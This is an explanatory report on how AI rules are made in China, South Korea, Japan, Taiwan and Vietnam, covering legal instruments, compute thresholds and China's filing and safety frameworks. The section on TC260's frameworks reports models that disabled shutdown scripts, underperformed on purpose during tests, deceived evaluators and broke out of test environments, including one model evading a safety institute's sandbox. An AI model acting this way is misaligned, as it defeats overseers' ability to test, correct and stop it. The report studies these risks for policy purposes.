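# How AI policy is made in East and Southeast Asia: the institutions, the advisers and the rules for frontier AI

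## What frontier AI rules are and who can make them

Governments in East and Southeast Asia regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, executive decrees, ministerial rules, voluntary guidelines and technical standards. China has had binding rules for companies that provide particular kinds of AI service since 2022. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam enacted national AI laws between January 2025 and March 2026, while Singapore has kept to voluntary guidance.

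Only a small part of the region's AI policy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, and other companies build products on top of it. The most capable models change every few months, so a legal definition of frontier AI becomes outdated unless lawmakers or regulators keep updating it.

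### Rules on models and rules on uses

Most AI law regulates how AI is used. A company that screens job applicants with an AI system, or a hospital that reads scans with one, has legal duties because a mistake can lose someone a job or harm their health. Those duties don't depend on how much computing power was used to train the system. Frontier rules apply to the model itself. They require its developer to assess and reduce risks before anyone knows what customers will do with it, because the concern is abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, that carry over into any product built on it.

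The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, which take effect at different times. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for recruitment and credit scoring will apply from December 2027 and those for medical devices from August 2028, while providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar split. The attorney Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, counts three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The Korean term high-impact AI means AI used in listed areas where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The trade news site PPC Land counts 11 entries on the list, including hiring, loan screening, medical devices and nuclear safety. High-performance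 AI is a separate term for very capable systems that are subject to safety duties. Japan's 2026 draft amendment uses the same term but defines it differently. A hiring tool built on a very large model could fall under both Korean categories, with different companies responsible for each set of duties.

### The instruments, from act to standard

An act is a law passed by a legislature. It can create fines, crimes and new agencies, and lower-ranking instruments must stay within its limits. Several Asian AI laws are basic acts, which set out principles, plans and institutions and leave most of the detail for later. Taiwan's basic act has 20 articles and places its obligations on the government, which has two years to bring other laws into line with it.

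A decree is a binding instrument with which the executive fills in the detail of an act. South Korea's shows the usual pace:

- The science ministry reported a draft to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.
- The public could comment until 22 December, as the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* announced.
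- The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, by the account in Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, one day before the act took effect.
- The government approved a revised version on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

It took about four and a half months to go from draft to signature, and the first revision came less than six months later, in July. But that revision followed an amendment to the act, so a determined legislature can move nearly as fast as a ministry.

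Whom a lobbyist should approach depends on whether a rule is in the act or in a decree. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, addresses its complaints about broad definitions and blunt regulatory triggers to the National Assembly, and asks the ministry only for a balanced decree. The executive can also add to the act's list of high-impact areas without a vote, because the last item on the list, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, is any other area with a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights that a presidential decree prescribes.

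A ministry or agency can make a ministerial rule on its own or jointly with others. China has relied on this form. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI took effect within 17 months of one another, going by the dates in *Asia*, a survey by the law firm Ashurst. South Korea has a similar instrument, the ministerial notice. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft decree that sets an amount of computation and has the science minister announce further criteria by notice. Under that draft, a company would have to read the act, the decree and the notice to know whether it has safety duties.

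Guidelines carry no legal penalty, and lawyers group them with codes and standards as soft law. A ministry can rewrite them at any time. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, updated it in 2020 and drafted a version for generative AI in 2024. But Ashurst points out that companies may struggle to tell how enforceable soft law is.

Specialist committees write technical standards, which contain the most detail. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI that specify which licences and collection records a company should hold for each source of training data. A standard has little force alone, but regulators can give it more by treating it as the way to comply with a binding rule. Legal 500 reports that European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. Vietnam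 had a similar gap in its government rules. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but the Prime Minister's list of systems needing outside assessment was still unpublished that month.

### Who takes part

Heads of government raise a policy's status and settle disputes between ministries. Japan's Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every minister. The lead ministry usually drafts the rules, which probably gives it the most influence over the wording. In South Korea, this is the Ministry of Science and ICT. Privacy and sector regulators can act under their own laws without waiting for a general AI act. South Korea's privacy commission published guidelines on data for generative AI in August 2025, five months before the AI Basic Act took effect.

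Legislatures pass acts, and some also do much of the drafting. In South Korea, a 2023 committee bill, a forerunner of the present act, merged seven earlier bills. Ruling parties have the most influence where they settle policy before a bill reaches the legislature. This is normal in one-party China and Vietnam, and in Japan the Liberal Democratic Party's policy committees have long reviewed government bills in advance.

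An advisory council is a group of outside experts that a government appoints to discuss and propose policy, but the power of these councils varies. South Korea's act provides for a committee under the President with up to 45 members, most of them civilians. When it recommends a change in the law, the relevant agencies must draw up a plan for responding, PPC Land reports. Taiwan's equivalent only has to meet once a year. Several governments also have an AI safety institute, a public or publicly backed body that tests models and advises on their risks.

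Outside government, companies comment on drafts, often through associations. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, told the South Korean ministry that it had serious concerns about the draft decree, including its transparency duties and impact assessments. Researchers supply technical content, such as where to set a numerical threshold. Civil society groups, which represent consumers, workers or people affected by automated decisions, can use the same public consultations as companies. Foreign governments look after the interests of their own firms. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to check compliance before they launch in Korea.

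### Measuring a model by its training

A frontier rule needs a test that a developer can apply before release. The EU and South Korea both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korea, which also applies further criteria.

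The estimate is simple enough to do by hand. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, so four more. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

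training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and in *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given token, and Epoch AI counts only those parameters.

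Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This figure is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4% below South Korea's. A 4% gap is a weak basis for deciding legal status. The European Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the developer's reported figure, which here gives a range of 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. South Korea's threshold falls within that range.

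The answer also depends on which computation is counted. The formula covers the main training run, but developers then refine a model with further training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts this further training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The same share would raise the example to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count this further training and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discarded. It may leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

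A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is within the range Epoch AI treats as typical, 30,000 H100s would take about 94 days to train the example model.

Speed, in FLOP per second, is an input to this calculation, and total FLOP is the output. People often confuse the two. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the widely used reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, at one point defined the unit in the EU rules as "floating point operations per second"; a later copy is correct. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* contains the same error. The abbreviation adds to the confusion because, as the mathematician Higham (2023) explains, "flops" has meant both a count of operations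 and a measure of computer speed. A forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, offers a sensible fix. The error matters because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per second would never apply to anyone. Reaching it would take a hundred million of the fastest supercomputers, which each perform around 10¹⁸ operations per second.

### What compute leaves out

Training compute doesn't measure the computation a model uses while it answers, and recent models get much better results by working longer on a problem. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less training compute, so the models just under a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the Commission's guidelines let the small model's developer leave out the compute that trained the larger model when counting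 its own. Erben and colleagues find that training compute tracks average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, which is a problem when the concern is one particular skill.

Training compute is a less direct measure of risk than of capability, because risk also depends on who has access to a model and how well society can defend itself. Erben and colleagues say the relation between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. They still defend compute thresholds, because a developer can estimate compute before training and outsiders, such as cloud providers, could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. They advise using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. The threshold is a weak measure of danger, but using it as a filter seems defensible to regulators who act first and to those who follow them.

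Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as more models exceed it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because the present one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission can do this alone, through a delegated act. A little over eight months later, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had still not committed to a change. Many models will eventually exceed the higher threshold too. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

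Regulators may not know which models are above the 10²⁶ threshold. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, met it, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which the American company xAI had released that February, was already above it. Without disclosure from the developer, a ministry has to rely on rough outside estimates. Even those that Epoch AI labels "likely" can be ten times too high or too low.

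### Other countries' models

That dependence on disclosure is a particular problem in this region because, outside China, most of the frontier models in use are foreign. Reliable public figures on use by country are scarce, so this claim rests mainly on where the leading developers are based, overwhelmingly the United States and China. A ministry in Seoul, Tokyo or Hanoi is therefore setting duties for companies whose staff, chips and records are mostly outside its jurisdiction.

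Governments can work around this in a few ways. They can attach duties to market access. Vietnam, for example, requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a legal contact point in the country, and China's generative AI rules cover services provided from abroad. Governments can also create indirect penalties, which punish a provider for refusing an official order or request for information rather than for the underlying conduct. Or they can pursue sovereign AI, a policy of securing domestic models, data or computing power to depend less on foreign suppliers. Each option has drawbacks, the most obvious being that a supplier who dislikes the terms can stay out of the market.

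The table lists the main instruments by date. The EU dates come from the Commission's own text, but the Asian dates come from secondary accounts rather than official gazettes. Taiwan's entry has no exact day. PPC Land gives 8 January 2025, which cannot be right because, in its own timeline, the cabinet sent the draft to the legislature on 28 August 2025.

| Instrument | Kind | Date | Source of date |
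|---|---|---|---|
| China: rules on recommendation algorithms | Ministerial rule | In force March 2022 | Ashurst |
| China: rules on synthetic media | Ministerial rule | In force January 2023 | Ashurst |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | Ministerial rule | In force August 2023 | Ashurst |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Guideline | April 2024 | Ashurst |
| EU: AI Act | Act | In force 1 August 2024; general-purpose model duties from 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
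| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Act | Enacted 21 January 2025; in force 22 January 2026 | PPC Land |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Act | Promulgated 4 June 2025 | PPC Land |
| Taiwan: AI Basic Act | Act | Between late August 2025 and March 2026 | PPC Land, corrected |
| Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence | Act | Passed 10 December 2025; in force 1 March 2026 | PPC Land |
| South Korea: enforcement decree | Decree | Signed 21 January 2026; revision approved 14 July 2026 | Digital Policy Alert; MLex |

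## China: how agencies, experts and companies write the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted the country's three ministerial rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and the national legislature voted on none of them. The CAC regulates the internet, and its main job is to control what people publish and read online. It has since had to share responsibility for AI with agencies that focus more on industry, research or security.

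### Who does what

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, worked backwards from the finished rules to find where each idea came from. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: changes in the world that create a problem; Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology, which determine how officials understand it; debate among scholars, journalists and companies about solutions; and the bureaucracy, which writes the text. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and in Sheehan's view most of the work on AI has happened in the last two.

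The Party's Central Committee decides which problems deserve regulation. In December 2020 it called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which no Party policy document had done before. Xi sets broad aims, and in a 2018 speech he asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan found no sign that Xi edits AI rules himself. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, prepares national laws, and the National People's Congress passes them.

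The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) lobbies the Central Committee to take up its issues and then drafts the rules, often with experts from bodies attached to other ministries. At the end it brings in those ministries to co-sign the rules, which gives them a stake in enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose engineers and analysts have worked closely with the CAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for research policy and ethics principles, and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed the rules on algorithms and synthetic media.

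TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards and guidance under the CAC's direction. Research institutes, universities and companies do much of the drafting. China also has an AI safety association that deals with foreign safety institutes, but it has no regulatory powers.

### Where the first two rules came from

In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance, whose news app Toutiao used algorithms to choose what each reader saw. Editors loyal to the Party could no longer choose the day's main story. The resulting rule, issued in December 2021, requires providers to "actively transmit positive energy" and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics.

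By then, other people had added to the rule. After journalists and academics documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules, it gained protections for workers. A campaign against large technology companies that year brought in limits on price discrimination. The rule also gave users the right to turn off recommendations. These clauses are hard to explain by censorship alone.

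The synthetic media rule shows how a company can influence the wording of a regulation. Sheehan's second study, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), traces regulators' alarm about face-swap videos through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020. Regulators took stopgap measures against particular apps while they asked policy analysts and technical bodies to explore options. Meanwhile, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, promoted "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfake", and the CAC put the new term in the rule's title. This was a modest victory, since the rule still requires labels on synthetic content that could mislead people and requires users to register under their real names.

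### The generative AI measures, from April to July 2023

The CAC finished the synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule formally covered generated text, but officials thought it inadequate because labels are more useful on a fake video than on a chatbot's answers, and because the rule left out services that work offline.

The CAC published a new draft, under its own name, on 11 April 2023. The final text is dated 10 July, though several law firms give 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the three-month turnaround unusually quick. The synthetic media rule had taken ten months from draft to final text, although the algorithm rule took only four.

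The table compares the main clauses. AGORA provides an English translation of the July text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products that serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; research and internal use fall outside |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
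| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, retrain and report it; no deadline |
| Real-name registration | Required | Clause removed |
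| Penalties where no other law applies | Include fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension; no separate fine |
| Support for industry | One general clause | Articles on innovation, shared computing power and public training data |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required |

The changes to the training data and output clauses probably mattered most to developers. Nobody can guarantee the truth of all the text scraped from millions of websites or of a chatbot's answers, so every provider would have breached the April wording from its first day. The July wording instead requires an effort that a company can document.

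The exemption for research and internal use matters more for frontier AI. A laboratory can train and test a model of any size without being subject to the measures, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public.

The evidence on who secured these changes is mostly circumstantial. Sheehan, writing while the text was still open to changes, described workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying about how to keep content controls without stifling a young industry. He lists Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, among the notable scholars in Chinese AI governance, but doesn't credit any of them with a particular edit. The final text moved in the direction companies wanted, but that doesn't show which companies influenced it.

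The evidence on the ministries is slightly better. Six other bodies signed the July text with the CAC. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, among them. Neither had signed the two earlier rules. Both exist to promote growth or research, which fits the new articles on innovation and the research exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, also found the CAC less prominent in the final version. The other ministries probably pushed for the softer text, but the CAC normally collects co-signatures at the end, so the signatures alone don't prove it.

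The CAC may also have expected to soften its April draft. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as a "makeshift effort" to assert control while companies were rushing into the market. If the CAC did expect this, the harsh draft was partly a starting point for negotiation, and outside critics deserve less credit for the changes. The duty to uphold core socialist values remained after the consultation.

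### Sheehan's account after three years

Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content. Other agencies have since moved in:

- In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.
- MIIT helped to guide an international action plan on AI ethics, which Zhang (2026), in *China unveils international AI ethics governance action plan at Shanghai conference*, reported that July.
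- The copyright authority plans its own generative AI rules and wants a fair-use system for training data, according to National Law Review's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan for Copyright Work Calls for AI Training Data*.
- Autonomous vehicles have a chapter in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the legislature reviewed in August, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) noted.

The CAC still controls chatbot registration and directs TC260's work on safety, so it has lost less ground than this list might suggest. Sheehan also thought the science ministry might gain influence as attention turned to the underlying technology. So far the NDRC, which he hadn't listed among the most significant agencies, has had the more visible role. It signed the 2023 measures and the agent policy, and one of its officials gave the latest public update on a national AI law.

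His view of Xi's role has held up fairly well. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". An expert committee linked to the science ministry had already included human control in its ethical norms in 2021, and TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. As the funnel would suggest, specialists had written the idea down well before Xi endorsed it.

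The account is weakest on timing. Sheehan expected a comprehensive AI law to build on the targeted rules "in the years ahead", but China has continued to issue targeted rules without passing such a law.

### Registration before release

The registration system began with the 2021 algorithm rule. A developer whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to disclose how it was trained, including the datasets, and complete a security self-assessment. The CAC published a shortened version of each filing. Some companies made more than five filings for a single app because it used several algorithms. Sheehan reports that CAC officials at early meetings understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it.

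Generative AI services now follow one of two routes, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from the consultancy AppInChina. A company that has developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed a model needs a full filing with the national CAC. A company whose app calls a model that has already completed this filing only needs to register with its local cyberspace office. Registration usually avoids a review of the original training data, but the app's provider must still have its own safety, privacy and moderation measures (Sabio, *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, 2026).

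TC260's security requirements of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for testing models. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and a set that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The first group of risks on the list is content that violates core socialist values, so much of the assessment tests the model's answers about politics. It also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

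An approved service receives a number, which the provider must display with the name of the model. The count has risen quickly in 2026:

| Cumulative total at | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations grew by 60% in four months and national filings by 26%, which suggests that much of the growth comes from companies building on other companies' models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the totals don't equal the number of models or companies. The June totals come from Sabio, the August totals from ABC Color, and the October totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

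The notice lists completed filings but no refusals, so it doesn't show how strict the CAC is. The system approves about two services a day, so it can hardly be closing the market to Chinese firms. Foreign firms have a harder time. Sabio warns that a firm with an overseas model or corporate structure may be unable to complete the process, although his own firm advises on market entry and has some interest in making it sound difficult.

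For frontier AI, the main weakness of the filing rules is that they cover only services offered to the public. A simple customer-service chatbot may need a filing, while a laboratory can use a far more capable model internally without one. Severe incidents can occur during internal testing, before there is a public service to register.

### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first version included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the 2025 version added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence would come first. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the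 new principle on loss of control to threats to human survival.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. It warns that models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. As well as scenarios, it now cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. The preface also highlights self-improving AI and the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could go beyond human control.

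The framework also gives practical advice in an appendix on agents. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, on the Korean news site OhmyNews, TC260 recommends giving each agent a unique identity and as few permissions as possible. TC260 also recommends that a person approve high-risk operations and that the operator revoke an agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. Another appendix sets out five grades of risk.

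TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily check their safety mechanisms. But it acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models, whose files anyone can download, and that the developer can't repair every copy. This is awkward for China, where companies have promoted open models heavily. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment run by the British AI Security Institute.

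However, the same document's general principles make promoting innovation the "first priority", and on catastrophic risk they commit China only to active research on common norms. The document's list of inherent risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. OhmyNews sees this as the clearest sign that Beijing defines AI risk differently from Washington.

### Which texts bind developers

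The frameworks are soft law, but OhmyNews describes how their content can pass into national standards, then industry rules and finally companies' own procedures. The May 2026 policy on AI agents is harder to classify. Reuters reports that it requires developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and that it leaves final decisions with users. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* calls it policy guidance. Because no penalty has been reported, it is safer to treat the policy as guidance that a regulator may later enforce through other rules.

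The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these. The legislature adopted the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Although the law is binding, the article assigns tasks to the state and creates no test that a frontier developer has to pass. It is probably useful in practice because regulators can cite it when they write more specific rules.

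The rules on human-like interaction services, in force since July 2026, are binding on companies. They cover chatbots that imitate a person, such as AI companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when someone spoke of suicide. By the end of October, the CAC had recorded one completed filing in this category. The rules address serious harm to individual users, which has little to do with a model's training compute or hacking ability.

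| Text | Does it bind developers? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public | Content, data and registration |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | No direct duty; it gives tasks to the state | Development and safety supervision |
| Rules on human-like services, July 2026 | Yes | Dependence and harm to users |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Best read as guidance | Agents acting out of control |
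| TC260's frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | No | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | Yes, once issued | Agent safety; still in drafting |

China has begun drafting the standard in the last row as a mandatory one, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's longer version of the Reuters report. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

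### The general AI law

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in May 2023. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no dedicated national AI law. The day before, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng had promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, with further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The justice minister had promised earlier in the year to speed up research on AI legislation, but neither official gave a date.

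Scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 that listed higher-risk activities requiring a permit. In March 2024 a group including Zhang Linghan proposed a law with extra duties for "critical AI". Zhejiang University produced another draft in October 2026. These texts have no official standing, but officials can borrow clauses from them, and according to Sheehan, Chinese regulators do draw on academics' work. Still, the delay in passing a law suggests that it was not caused by a shortage of drafts.

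Officials have good reasons to delay a general law. It would force ministries to settle who is in charge, and it would lock in choices that the CAC can now revise within months. The targeted rules also deal with the most urgent problems, so delay does less harm.

### Talks with the United States

AI was on the agenda when Xi met President Trump in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

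The dialogue creates no duties for developers, but it could affect Chinese rules if officials agree on what counts as an incident, since a domestic reporting duty would need the same definition. Beijing is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The legislature ratified the agreement on the organization on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and TC260's framework had already named it as a platform for safety cooperation.

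### How far severe risk has become a regulatory concern

Concern in China about frontier AI risks appears in policy documents as well as speeches. Each version of TC260's account of loss of control has been more specific than the last, and the latest draws on incidents rather than speculation. Officials who run the system now raise loss of control too. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The agent policy calls for technical controls, and a mandatory standard is forthcoming. Tse argues that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

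Chinese law requires AI providers to uphold core socialist values, and to register if their service could influence public opinion. It imposes no comparable binding duty based on a model's ability to attack a power grid or deceive its testers. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises six AI risks that State Security Minister Chen Yixin set out in the CAC's magazine. Political security comes first and AI-driven cyberattack second, but AI escaping human control isn't on the list. The government also wants AI used much more widely. Its digital plan aims to raise adoption of smart devices and agents from 40% in 2025 to over 90% by 2030, as Biometric Update reports.

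On present evidence, the second reading better describes the binding rules, while the first describes what officials are now drafting. The two can also support each other. A government that wants agents almost everywhere has a commercial reason to make them controllable, and it could add a test for dangerous abilities to the checks the CAC already makes before services are released. It would have to extend those checks to models that never reach the public. The first real sign of whether it intends to will be whether the mandatory agent standard covers agents that companies run only for themselves.

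## Japan, 2023 to 2025: a law without penalties

Japan promulgated its AI Promotion Act on 4 June 2025. The Act tells companies to cooperate with the government on AI but sets no penalty for refusing. In February 2024, four lawyers and an academic working with the ruling party had proposed fines and criminal penalties for developers of frontier models. Three of the five later served on the government bodies that chose the milder approach.

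### The ruling party's proposal

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) formed a project team on AI in early 2023 under Masaki Taira, a member of the lower house. The team published a white paper that April. Its sequel, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), called the first paper the Big Bang of Japanese AI and set the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. Taira, by then digital minister, repeated that aim in February 2025.

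The team was considering binding rules at the same time. Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* (2024) described plans for a law with penal rules for companies such as OpenAI that develop foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. In February 2024, the lawyers Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano and the Hitotsubashi University professor Ikugai published an outline, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). They belonged to a working group of the project team. However, the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2024) described the text as a private proposal, so it was never party policy.

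Under the outline, the government would designate developers whose models passed some test of size or purpose. Each would have to:

- test its models for safety in high-risk areas, using its own staff or outsiders;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- protect unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
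- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what its models can and can't do;
- support research on risks to society.

The proposal adapted these duties from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government. Industry would write the detailed standards, and developers would report regularly to the government or to a third party such as Japan's AI safety institute. After a breach or an incident, officials could demand information and inspect premises. The proposal left open the size of the fines, how to measure model size, and how far the law would apply abroad.

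They justified all this with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI, offers its model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, an American model causes an incident, and its developer deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers, while Japan gets less information, and later. The main argument for penalties was therefore that they would help Japan get information in time.

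BSA, which represents large software companies, supported the outline's aims and welcomed the role it gave the private sector (BSA 2024).

### From the party to the study group

The AI Strategy Council, a group of eight experts, had been advising the government on AI policy since May 2023. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired it. Two other members came from the same university, and the other five came from the International University of Japan, the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Sony Research, the cloud company Sakura Internet and the creative agency Cork. The law firm's member was Okada, who co-wrote the LDP outline.

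In May 2024, a Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper on AI rules still had a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Cabinet Office slides from that year raised the possibility of correcting or removing AI that people were likely to misuse. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2025) described the party and government papers together as strong signs that Japan was moving toward regulating large models.

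The government set up an AI study group under the council in July 2024 and asked it whether Japan needed a law. Matsuo chaired this group too. Its 14 members came from:

- **Universities:** Tokyo, Hitotsubashi, Osaka, Tohoku and Chuo
- **Law firms:** Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Nishimura & Asahi
- **Companies and business groups:** Fujitsu, NTT, the business federation Keidanren (through an NEC employee), the Japan Deep Learning Association and the Software Association of Japan
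- **Consumer and public bodies:** the national association of consumer advisers and Japan's AI safety institute

Ikugai and Tonomura, two more authors of the outline, were among them.

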